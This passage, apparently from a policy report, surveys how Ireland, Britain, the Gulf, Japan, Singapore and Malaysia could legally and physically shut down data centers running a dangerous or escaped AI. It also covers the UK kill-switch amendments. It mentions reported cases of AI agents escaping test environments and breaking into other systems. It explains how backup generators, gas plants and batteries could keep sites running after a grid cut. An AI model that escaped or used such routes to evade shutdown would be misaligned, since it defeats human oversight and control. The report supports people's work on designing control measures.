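The regulator could reduce the risk without giving up the plants. The grid companies already have to write the generation requirement into each new connection agreement. They could add a clause requiring the owner to shut down the plant and the backup generators if the state lawfully orders it. An operator determined to keep running could still break the contract, but the clause would save hours of legal argument if the operator was only being cautious. The 2025 policy includes no such clause.

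### Gas without a grid connection

While the 2021 direction kept developers off the electricity grid, some looked to the gas network instead. An "islanded" data center burns gas from the national gas network in its own power plant and has no connection to the electricity grid, so EirGrid can't cut its power. Government policy is against such sites. The CRU repeated this in December 2025 but added no new rules for gas connections.

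Gas Networks Ireland, the state-owned company that runs the pipelines, must by law accommodate data centers that apply. Seventeen planned sites have asked for gas, according to The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to be offered cut-price gas* (2026). At their peak, they would use as much gas as six 500-megawatt power stations. Many of these sites probably want the gas for the generation that the electricity policy requires, so the number of requests is weak evidence of how many sites would be islanded.

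A state can physically cut off gas separately from electricity. Gas Networks Ireland controls the supply to each large customer, and a gas turbine stops within minutes of losing pressure unless it can switch to another fuel. But a government that had prepared only for an electricity cut would have to start the legal work again for gas.

The regulator fears a gas shortfall of 9 to 18 percent in a severe cold spell, so in 2026 it proposed giving Gas Networks Ireland a contractual right to interrupt supply to new customers that connect to the high-pressure network and use more than 50 megawatts of gas at their peak. At 45 percent efficiency, that much gas produces about 22 megawatts of electricity, so an islanded AI campus would easily exceed the threshold.

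The proposal would not apply to existing contracts. It would also exempt gas plants that have their own grid connection and sell into the wholesale market, the arrangement the electricity policy calls for at the largest data centers. A plant behind a data center's own meter would be interruptible, so the right would cover the kind of plant that is hardest to separate from its data center by opening switches on the grid.

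The regulator first presented the idea as cheaper gas in return for possible interruptions. Ní Aodha (2026) reports in *Reduced gas prices for data centres ruled out by energy regulator* that by the end of September the regulator had ruled out a discount for data centers. Without a discount, developers have less reason to welcome the clause.

Even a good interruption clause would have the same weakness as the curtailment rules for electricity. It would be meant to save gas during a cold spell, and the CRU expects data centers that lose their gas to either reduce their work or switch to diesel. To stop an islanded site with diesel in reserve, the authorities would have to cut off its gas and also prevent its generators from running on diesel.

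### How much AI runs in Ireland

Irish data centers mostly run cloud services. Data Centre Review's *Data centres consumed 23% of Ireland’s electricity in 2025* (2026) attributes their growth since 2015 to large cloud companies and colocation. The main owners are colocation companies and Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. None of those four is publicly known to train its largest models in Ireland, and companies began to build very large training sites elsewhere during the years when Irish grid connections were hardest to get.

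Amazon and Microsoft both offer customers finished AI models through their Irish cloud regions, so at least some of the electricity goes to AI chips. The companies don't publish how much. If it were a tenth of the average load, it could power about 58,000 GPUs. That would be more than enough for an escaped AI to run many copies of itself, though many of the GPUs would be in separate buildings and hard to use for one large training run.

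Cutting power to a Dublin data center would do more damage than cutting power to one that held only AI chips, because a European hospital or bank may keep its records in the same building. Amazon or Microsoft could switch off only the AI machines in minutes, if the company was willing and still controlled them. Ordering the cloud company to do this is therefore a much better first step for Ireland than ordering EirGrid, the grid operator, to cut the power.

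This may change as new sites open. In September 2026, a parliamentary committee heard that data centers designed for AI each need more power than 100,000 homes (The Irish Times, *New data centres designed for AI*, 2026). Such a campus would have fewer uninvolved customers than a cloud site, so officials could disconnect it with less harm to others. It would also have to provide its own power plant.

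Irish ministers would also have financial reasons to hesitate. Ten companies, most of them American multinationals, pay more than half of the country's corporation tax, and a government that shut down one of their data centers by mistake would worry about losing future investment. The decision would be much easier if the evidence of danger came from Washington or from the company itself. If it came only from Irish officials and the company denied it, the dispute could last longer than the data center's diesel supply.

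## Britain: existing emergency powers and the rejected AI shutdown power

In 2026, British legislators drafted a power to order a data center to shut down because of what an AI is doing there. Chinese, German and Irish law have no such power. The government rejected the proposal in September, so a minister who needed to stop an AI would have to use older emergency laws, most of which deal only with energy shortages. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is broader, but ministers didn't use its emergency powers even during the Covid pandemic.

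The state owns NESO, which balances supply and demand on the British grid, but private companies own the lines and switches. An order to disconnect a data center would eventually reach one of these companies, whose managers would want to know which law required them to obey.

### Powers over electricity and fuel

Under section 96 of the Electricity Act 1989, a minister can direct a grid company to take a specific action, which could include disconnecting one named data center. The company must comply whatever its other duties are. The section also seems to cover anyone who generates electricity under an exemption from licensing, so the minister could probably order a data center to shut down its own power plant. The minister has to consult the company first, but that might take only one phone call.

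But the minister can use section 96 only to protect electricity installations or to limit the effects of a civil emergency, which the Act defines as one likely to disrupt electricity supplies. Section 96 would therefore cover an AI that was breaking into power stations, but not one that was emptying bank accounts, unless the minister had reason to think it would attack the grid next.

The Energy Act 1976 lets ministers regulate or prohibit the supply and use of both fuel and electricity, so they could in principle use this one law to cut a data center's grid connection, diesel deliveries and gas. In normal times they may do this only to save energy. For wider powers they need an Order in Council, a formal order that the monarch makes on ministers' advice, and there must be an actual or threatened emergency affecting fuel or electricity supplies. In September 2000 ministers obtained an order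 within days of protesters blockading oil refineries. An AI that did not affect or threaten energy supplies would not justify an order under this Act or section 96.

The Electricity Supply Emergency Code is the government's plan for using these two acts in a long shortage. Ministers would first tell businesses to use less power. If that wasn't enough, distribution operators would begin rota disconnections, cutting off blocks of customers in turn for about three hours at a time. Hospitals and other essential sites can apply for protected status, though the code generally expects applicants to install their own generators where they can. Protection would matter little to a data center with generators, since three large sites ran on theirs for about half a day in the North Hyde outage. The code provides no way to single out a customer based on what its computers are doing.

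Britain also kept the EU's emergency grid code in domestic law when it left the EU, so a large site can be disconnected to protect the grid on much the same grounds as in the EU.

### The Civil Contingencies Act

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act lets the government make emergency regulations, which can do almost anything an act of Parliament can. One set of regulations could order a named data center to shut down, forbid it to start its generators and let officials enter if the operator refused. The monarch normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting would cause serious delay.

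Under the Act, an event counts as an emergency if it threatens serious damage to human welfare in some part of the United Kingdom. Such damage includes loss of life and the disruption of health services, communications and the supply of money, food or energy. An AI attacking British hospitals or banks would fit this definition well.

Ministers can use the Act only when the United Kingdom is threatened, although the event causing the threat can take place abroad. If an AI in a building near London attacked only American hospitals, they would find it hard to use the Act, even though no other government would have authority over the building. They could argue that the AI would soon attack British targets, or leave the case to the police, who can seize computers used for a crime.

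Ministers must also show that the need is urgent and that existing law would be too slow or too weak. The regulations must be proportionate, and a court can strike them down. They lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although the government can make new ones. A month is probably long enough to deal with an attack, but regulations that expire so soon are a poor basis for a years-long effort to stop a company from training a dangerous model.

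The Act could therefore support a shutdown at the site itself, which backup diesel generators could not delay. But lawyers would have to write the regulations during the emergency, and the operator would have no equipment or rehearsed procedure for carrying them out.

### Sobel's amendment

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates Britain's cyber security rules and extends them to data centers. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a new clause, NC12, after working on it with a campaign group. Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, sponsored the clause.

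UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have allowed ministers to give themselves "last-resort powers" through regulations. Even if the Bill had passed with the amendment, ministers would not have had the powers until they wrote those regulations. A minister could then have ordered the shutdown of a whole data center or of only an AI system there, which would have spared the other tenants.

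Before giving the order, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things. Something had compromised the security or operation of a computer system covered by the Bill, broadly one that supports services essential to Britain. An AI system "used or deployed" by a data center had caused or contributed to this, whether or not it was acting on its own. And the result was a catastrophic risk, which the clause defines as a reasonable likelihood of at least one of the following:

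- large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services
- significant degradation of the country's national security, defense or intelligence capabilities
- severe, large-scale harm to human life

The regulations would have to require operators of any data center that trains or runs AI to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order, provide a secure channel for receiving one and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, operators could not resume until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. Failure to meet these requirements would be a criminal offense. If a minister reasonably believed that an operator was committing or about to commit this offense, the regulations could let officials close the premises and turn off the systems.

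Like an Irish injunction, NC12 would act on the computers themselves and doesn't mention the grid, so backup power would make no difference. If a minister took two hours to decide and the operator needed half an hour to shut down, the computers would stop after two and a half hours. After a grid cut, a site with 48 hours of diesel would keep running for two days.

An operator who refused would still delay the shutdown, because officials would have to go to the building. But they would arrive with clear authority to switch off the machines, and the requirements for restarting would address any attempt to resume the next day.

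The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of the order and try to arrange a debate in each House, but Parliament would have no vote on whether the shutdown continued. If officials had closed the premises or turned off the systems, the minister would have to give the operator a written notice explaining the action and the right to apply to the High Court. A judge could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, or order compensation. Since the notice would follow the action, a court case could shorten a shutdown but would be unlikely to prevent one.

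The wording leaves a large gap, because "used or deployed" means made available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom, or to providers of essential services. A model that a company was still testing internally would not count, even if it had escaped and was attacking British banks. This case is realistic. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all recently admitted that AI agents escaped test environments and broke into other companies' systems. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, wrote on X that the clause would also help if someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. But the minister would have no grounds for an order while such a system was in development and had not yet compromised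 anything.

### The version in the House of Lords

The Commons debated NC12 with many other amendments on 16 June 2026, and the Bill went to the House of Lords the next day without it. By 26 August, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had proposed a revised version in the Lords with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding. According to ITPro, he told the BBC that the powers would be a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure.

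His text, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), adds duties for companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale, as well as for data center operators. Anyone who fails to meet them could go to prison for up to two years. The text also closes much of the gap in Sobel's version, because the AI behind the emergency only has to be operating from a data center. A minister could therefore act against an unreleased model, but only by shutting down the whole data center. The narrower order applies only to AI systems already deployed on a substantial scale.

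The table compares the two amendments with the Civil Contingencies Act. The entries are inferences from the wording, on the assumption that any harm is severe enough.

| Situation | Sobel | Clement-Jones | Civil Contingencies Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A widely used AI in a British data center attacks British hospitals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An unreleased AI escapes a test in a British data center and attacks British banks | No | Yes | Yes |
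| An AI in a British data center attacks only foreign hospitals | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| A company in Britain is training a dangerous AI that has done no harm yet | No | No | Only if an emergency is about to occur |
| An AI on foreign servers attacks British hospitals | Nothing to shut down | Nothing to shut down | Nothing to shut down |

Clement-Jones told peers that the government lacked "clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown", as LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) reports. The Civil Contingencies Act probably gives ministers enough power in the first two situations, even if that power is not clear. Both amendments add preparation, which would save hours.

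### The government's answer

On 11 September, a government spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". The spokesperson added that blocking access to models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Officials said they were considering whether the most significant risks warranted further targeted measures.

The government was meanwhile seeking broad powers of its own in the same Bill. The Bill would let ministers give directions to regulated companies, including data center operators, when a compromise of their computer systems threatens national security. Government amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would extend these directions to more companies and let ministers order a company to stop using, remove or disable another supplier's products or facilities. In an urgent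 case, ministers could make a company subject to directions immediately, but would need Parliament's approval within 28 days.

If an AI had taken control of the data center's own systems, a direction to switch off the affected machines might well be lawful under this part of the Bill. The powers apply less clearly if the AI belonged to a tenant and was attacking other organizations while the data center's own systems worked normally. They also don't require operators to prepare for a shutdown. Still, the government may end up with a limited shutdown power after rejecting one designed for AI.

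On 19 October, the government proposed another amendment, this one on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to find out how cyber security incidents involving AI happen and prevent repeats, and ministers would set the details later in regulations after consulting the industry. This could improve the government's understanding of the next incident but would not help it stop one in progress.

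The Bill had not yet become law. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists committee sittings in the Lords on 1 and 3 September. Peers don't vote at these sittings, so Clement-Jones could not have passed his clause there against the government's opposition, but he could propose it again at a later stage. If the Lords passed it, the Commons could remove it. The government appears to have a comfortable majority for this, since an amendment on digital sovereignty was defeated in June by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

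### Whether a national shutdown is worth having

The government's objection partly fails to address what Sobel and Clement-Jones proposed. They wanted to stop machines in Britain, whereas blocking access means keeping British users away from a model that may be running in Virginia.

The underlying point still applies to their proposals, because shutting down the British machines would leave any copies abroad running. By the estimates given earlier, Britain, Canada, the Gulf and the rest of Asia outside China together have about 13 percent of the world's AI compute, so shutting down every AI chip in Britain would leave at least 87 percent unaffected.

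Supporters reply that a state needs power over what runs on its own soil. Miotti wrote in a post on X, quoted by Computer Weekly, that Britain isn't truly sovereign on AI if it can't "pull the plug" within its borders. Sobel argued that having data centers in the country allows the government to regulate them, according to the Commons debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

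Which side is right depends on where the AI is running. If it has escaped from a test but is still confined to one British building, a quick shutdown could end the incident, and the risk of copies abroad is a reason to act faster. If it is already running in ten countries, a British shutdown would do little more than remove some of its computing power. If it has only ever run abroad, the shutdown power is useless. Since most AI compute is in the United States, Britain is more likely to face an AI running partly or entirely abroad than one confined to a British building.

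But any country could use the government's reasoning to decline to shut down its machines, because other countries might leave theirs running. An agreement to switch off chips together, like the one Barnett describes, would require each government to have the legal power to do its part.

A better objection is that the shutdown equipment could itself be dangerous. In the June debate, one MP warned that Norway and Denmark had found hundreds of buses imported from China with kill switches that could have disabled their public transport. NC12 would put shutdown equipment and a secure government channel in every British data center that trains or runs AI. An attacker who broke into that system could switch off hospital records and payment services, and a hostile AI might be good at breaking in. Requiring a person at the site to check each order and carry it out by hand would reduce this risk but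 delay each shutdown by a few minutes.

Foreign ownership limits what Britain could achieve with either its existing powers or the rejected one. The chair of the Commons science committee told MPs that, by an official estimate, Amazon and Microsoft have 70 to 80 percent of Britain's public cloud market. Both companies would have to obey a British order covering a data center in Britain, but they could run the same AI for the same customers from another country. She also pointed out that the US government had recently withdrawn foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model. The US government can therefore cut off AI services to British users in a way that the British government can't.

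Copies may exist abroad, so Britain has good reason not to rely on a national shutdown, but that is a weak argument against having the power to order one. The harm a mistaken order could do is a stronger argument for caution, and the High Court could limit that harm only after the order was made.

### Pausing training, and new on-site generation

In November 2026, a House of Commons committee called for powers to pause the training of AI models and suspend AI services. A power to pause training would cover the fourth situation in the table, which neither amendment covers. A power to suspend services would apply to the company, so it might also cover a model that runs abroad and serves British users. The company could comply by blocking those users, though, and keep running the model for everyone else. The government doesn't have to accept the committee's recommendations.

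Britain may be making some data centers harder to shut down by cutting grid power. The Data Centre Covenant of October 2026 allows some sites to generate their own power temporarily, presumably so that they can open before their full grid connection is ready. If the generators can run without the grid, disconnecting the site will not stop its computers. To shut down the generators, a minister would need section 96, the Energy Act or emergency regulations, and the first two apply only if the AI threatens energy supplies. The shutdown clause suggested earlier for Irish connection agreements would also suit these permissions.

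## The Gulf, Japan and Southeast Asia: state utilities and self-powered campuses

In Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), state companies buy, dispatch and deliver electricity, and the UAE's national security adviser controls the firm behind the emirate's planned AI campus. A leader who wanted to cut the campus's power would face fewer legal obstacles than a British or German minister, but would be shutting down his own government's flagship investment.

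In 2011, Japan's government legally required large customers of the country's private utilities to use less electricity. Malaysia and Singapore are neighbors but have treated new data centers in nearly opposite ways.

### What is running in Abu Dhabi

The Emirati and American governments announced the UAE-US AI Campus in May 2025. They planned 5 gigawatts of data centers, which American cloud companies would use to serve customers across the region (US Department of Commerce, 2025). G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is building the first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE that OpenAI and Oracle will operate (Converge Digest).

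The official announcement, mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), scheduled the first 200 megawatts for 2026. In August, an executive at Khazna, the data center company building the site, said that two 100-megawatt buildings were enclosed and that workers were installing equipment inside, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). In late October it was still unclear how far the work had progressed, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) put the first phase at 500 megawatts by the end of the year, but the other sources give 200. The campus is therefore unlikely to end 2026 with more than 200 megawatts running, enough for about 130,000 GPUs.

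The project's later phases may be built elsewhere. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE. Officials now expect to spread the project over several sites and are considering underground halls, air defenses and more backup power, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Backup power that could keep a site running after an air raid would also keep it running if the government cut its grid supply.

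### Three energy sources and one grid

The campus is supposed to run on nuclear, solar and gas power, but the plants feed the public grid rather than supplying the campus directly.

The Barakah nuclear plant has a capacity of 5.6 gigawatts and supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity in 2024, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission & Distribution 2026* (2026), a legal guide. Al Dhafra, a new gas plant, will add 1 gigawatt. Masdar, a state-owned renewable energy company, is building 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries, which together should deliver 1 gigawatt day and night. Both projects are due to open in 2027, according to MEES, an energy news service. Until then, the first buildings will have to share the existing plants with other customers.

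A few state companies handle all this power. Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC) is Abu Dhabi's only buyer of bulk electricity and dispatches it. TAQA owns the transmission and distribution businesses and is developing Al Dhafra. The two companies are extending the grid to carry the new output to new customers, according to their announcement on Zawya. If TAQA disconnected the campus, the campus would lose nuclear, solar and gas power at once.

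The grid could easily absorb the loss of 200 megawatts of demand. The UAE used 173 terawatt-hours in 2025, The National reports, an average of nearly 20 gigawatts, so the first buildings would account for about 1 percent of demand. A finished 5-gigawatt campus would account for a quarter, and dispatchers would have to disconnect it in stages. Spreading it over ten sites would make each step smaller, but officials would have more sites to check.

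A data center can also apply for a "self-supply" license to generate its own power, according to the Middle East chapter of the Chambers guide (Hundt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026). Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, says these licenses have made larger private plants possible. Private grids remain largely prohibited unless the authorities approve them, so Abu Dhabi's energy department should know which sites could keep running if the grid supply were cut. It could require sites to shut down in an emergency as a condition of each license.

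Batteries as large as Masdar's would make it much harder to cut off a data center's power if they were on its own side of the meter. They could run a 1-gigawatt site for 19 hours, and the solar panels would recharge them the next day. Saudi Arabia may get a campus like this. The same Middle East chapter describes a 1.5-gigawatt project at NEOM, a new development on the Red Sea. The project should run entirely on renewable energy, with a first phase by 2028. If it has its own plants and doesn't need the grid, Saudi officials will have to stop it through the operator.

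### More able to cut power, but less willing

Chambers describes ordinary rules on disconnection and on notice before planned interruptions, but no emergency power to cut off a particular customer. This probably wouldn't delay the leadership for long, because the UAE's president also rules Abu Dhabi and can issue laws there himself. EWEC and TAQA would also be unlikely to resist his instruction.

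If new sites go into the mountains of Ras Al Khaimah or Fujairah, two of the northern emirates, the order would have to reach another company, Etihad Water and Electricity, the federal utility that serves that area. The president could instruct it too, but officials would have to prepare procedures with both utilities.

The leadership might not need to cut grid power to stop the computing. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42. He could tell the company to shut down the machines and leave the generators off, and the computing would stop within minutes.

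But if the evidence of danger was unclear, the official who would normally warn the president would also control a company with a lot to lose. The state is also becoming a large customer. On 2 November 2026, its oil company, ADNOC, announced a partnership with G42 and OpenAI to use AI in planning production and trading oil, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026). If any of that work ran at the campus, a shutdown could disrupt the country's main industry.

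The government has also tied its reputation to the project. Its ambassador in Washington said the UAE was "all in on American tech" (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026).

State control therefore makes a cut easier to carry out but harder to decide on. The rulers would have strong reason to act in an obvious emergency, such as an AI attacking the desalination plants that supply drinking water. They would be more likely to wait if the first signs were a few strange log entries that a G42 engineer thought were harmless.

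### What American chip licenses can do

The United States decides who in the UAE may receive its advanced AI chips. A July 2026 rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets Emirati government agencies, eight American companies and two Emirati ones, G42 and Core42, receive them without a license. The American companies include OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft. State-owned corporations such as TAQA don't qualify as government agencies.

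The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. If they haven't become American companies by then, they must apply to keep it. G42 plans to become an American company with mostly American investors, according to people cited in Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*.

Refusing a license would stop future deliveries but not switch off chips already in use. The rule also covers transfers within the country, so if officials seized G42's machines and gave them to a state-owned company, that company would normally need American permission. To shut the cluster down quickly, Washington would do better to call OpenAI and Oracle, which will operate it.

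Dependence on American chips could also discourage a cut. If the Emirati government disconnected American tenants and Washington thought the cut was an overreaction, G42 might find it harder to renew its approval. If both governments agreed on the danger, Washington's influence would help, because the tenants, landlord and utility would all receive the same instruction.

### Japan's compulsory limits in 2011

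On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and shut down many other power stations in eastern Japan. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) began load shedding three days later, cutting off groups of districts for about three hours at a time. To avoid more blackouts that summer, the government used Article 27 of the Electricity Business Act for the first time since the oil crisis of 1974.

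The limits took effect on 1 July and applied to customers with contracts for at least 500 kilowatts from TEPCO or its northern neighbor, Tohoku Electric. On weekdays between 9 a.m. and 8 p.m., these customers had to keep their peak demand 15 percent below the previous summer's. Anyone who deliberately exceeded the limit risked a fine of up to 1 million yen, about $12,000 at the time.

The economy ministry set milder targets for hospitals, railways and some other users, including data centers, which run day and night and can't move their work to the evening as easily as a factory can. The steadier a site's demand, the less it had to cut, and the steadiest sites apparently didn't have to cut at all. Many large AI data centers would have a good claim to the same treatment, since their demand changes little from hour to hour, even when training makes it swing from second to second.

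TEPCO's peak that summer was about 49 gigawatts, 18 percent below the 2010 peak of 60 gigawatts. Part of the fall came from milder weather and voluntary savings by households, not from the law. The fine alone would hardly have deterred a large company, so most managers probably complied to avoid blackouts and public disgrace.

Under these limits, customers had to reduce their own demand, and the utilities metered them but didn't disconnect anyone. The limits covered only electricity from the grid, so a company could comply by running a generator. For a 100-megawatt data center without any relief from the limits, replacing 15 megawatts for 11 hours takes about 43,000 liters of diesel, a little more than one tanker load a day.

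The law permits much more than a 15 percent reduction. In a shortage, the minister can restrict the purposes for which customers use electricity, or set a day and time when they must stop using it. A Japanese government could therefore in principle ban the use of grid power for AI training while allowing it for other computing. A later reform moved this authority to another article but still requires a shortage, so the minister couldn't use it merely because an AI was dangerous.

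A 2025 law on cyber defense would suit that case better. It lets the police, and in some cases the armed forces, break into servers used for a serious attack and disable them. Like an Irish injunction, it is directed at the computers, regardless of their power source. But officials would need to identify the right servers and find a way to break into them, and an AI could have copies on other machines.

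### Singapore's pause and Johor's growth

Singapore stopped approving most new data centers in 2019, mainly because data centers used so much of the country's land and electricity. They consumed about 7 percent of its electricity in 2020. Existing sites kept running during the pause, as they did under Ireland's connection limits. The pause ended in 2022, and the government chose four projects totaling about 80 megawatts in the first round of applications afterwards.

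Many developers went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. By mid-2025, the Malaysian utility Tenaga Nasional had signed contracts to supply data centers with about 6 gigawatts, close to a third of the record peak demand on the peninsula's grid. The finished sites used only a small part of that power. Johor's government then rejected some applications to save water and electricity.

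The pause also moved computing to a grid that Singapore's government doesn't control. If a company in Singapore rents GPUs in Johor and its AI escapes there, Singapore's officials can only ask Malaysia to disconnect the GPUs.

Within Singapore, a minister can order any person or organization under the Cybersecurity Act 2018 to take measures against a serious and imminent cyber threat to essential services, national security, the economy or public safety. The minister could probably order a data center to shut down the affected machines and keep the generators off. The Act also covers threats to foreign relations, so it might apply even if the AI was attacking only hospitals abroad, a case the British powers probably don't cover. No minister is known to have used the Act to close a data center.

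If the operator refused, the government could try to cut the power through the grid. The Energy Market Authority regulates the electricity industry and runs the dispatch center, so the dispatchers work for the state. The lines belong to SP Group, which a state investment company owns.

The damage from a mistaken order could spread quickly. In October 2023, a cooling fault at one Equinix data center disrupted two large banks in Singapore, and about 2.5 million payments and cash machine transactions failed. Officials would therefore want to try shutting down particular machines before shutting down a whole building.

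Malaysia also has a dominant utility, Tenaga, which owns the peninsula's transmission and distribution grids. State-linked funds hold large stakes in it. Tenaga can disconnect customers for stealing electricity or not paying, but those grounds would not cover an AI company that pays for its electricity. The federal government would probably need emergency legal powers to cut off such a company.

The broadest emergency power is in Article 150 of Malaysia's constitution. Once the king has proclaimed an emergency, the government can issue ordinances with the force of law while Parliament isn't sitting. During the pandemic, the king refused the prime minister's request for an emergency in October 2020 but agreed to one in January 2021. The resulting ordinance let the authorities take temporary possession of land, buildings and other property. A similar ordinance could cover a data center's grid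 supply and generators, but the government would first have to persuade the king to proclaim an emergency.

Narrower laws might be quicker. The Communications and Multimedia Act lets the king or an authorized minister withdraw the use of network facilities during a public emergency or in the interest of public safety. This could cut an AI off from the internet but wouldn't stop the chips. Diesel is a controlled good under the Control of Supplies Act, so officials could also restrict deliveries to a site's generators.

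### Large sites, one utility and foreign tenants

The table lists who would act in each place. Its entries are inferences from laws and company roles, because none of these governments has disconnected a data center to stop an AI.

| Place | Who could order an existing site to stop | Who would disconnect it | What could keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi | The ruler, through state companies | TAQA, on EWEC's instructions | Sites with backup power or a self-supply plant |
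| Japan | The economy minister in a shortage; police in a cyberattack | Regional grid company | Sites with generators |
| Peninsular Malaysia | The federal government, after a proclamation of emergency | Tenaga | Sites with generators |
| Singapore | A minister, under the Cybersecurity Act | SP Group, on the dispatch center's instructions | Sites with generators, and rented machines in Johor |

With a single utility, the state knows which company to call, and that company can easily find very large sites. Tenaga has had to search for thousands of small premises where people stole electricity to mine cryptocurrency, but it has signed a supply contract for each large data center in Johor.

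Foreign tenants make it harder to keep the work stopped. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, rents data center capacity in Johor, and American companies will use much of the Abu Dhabi campus. A tenant with enough chips in its home country could resume the work there, so the host government might have to ask that country's government to forbid it.

Washington has less influence over chips in Johor than over those in Abu Dhabi. Because Malaysia is outside certain country groups, Washington enforces its license requirement for advanced chips there mainly against companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes, according to the Federal Register rule. A Malaysian company can therefore buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese customer, unless the rules Washington is preparing prevent this.

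A state-owned grid doesn't help other countries shut down an AI that the host government wants to keep running. Suppose the tenant in Abu Dhabi asked for a shutdown and the Emirati authorities refused because their own agencies relied on the system. The tenant could try to disable its software remotely, but officials could cut the outside connection and keep the power on. The United States could refuse to send more chips, but the installed ones would keep working.
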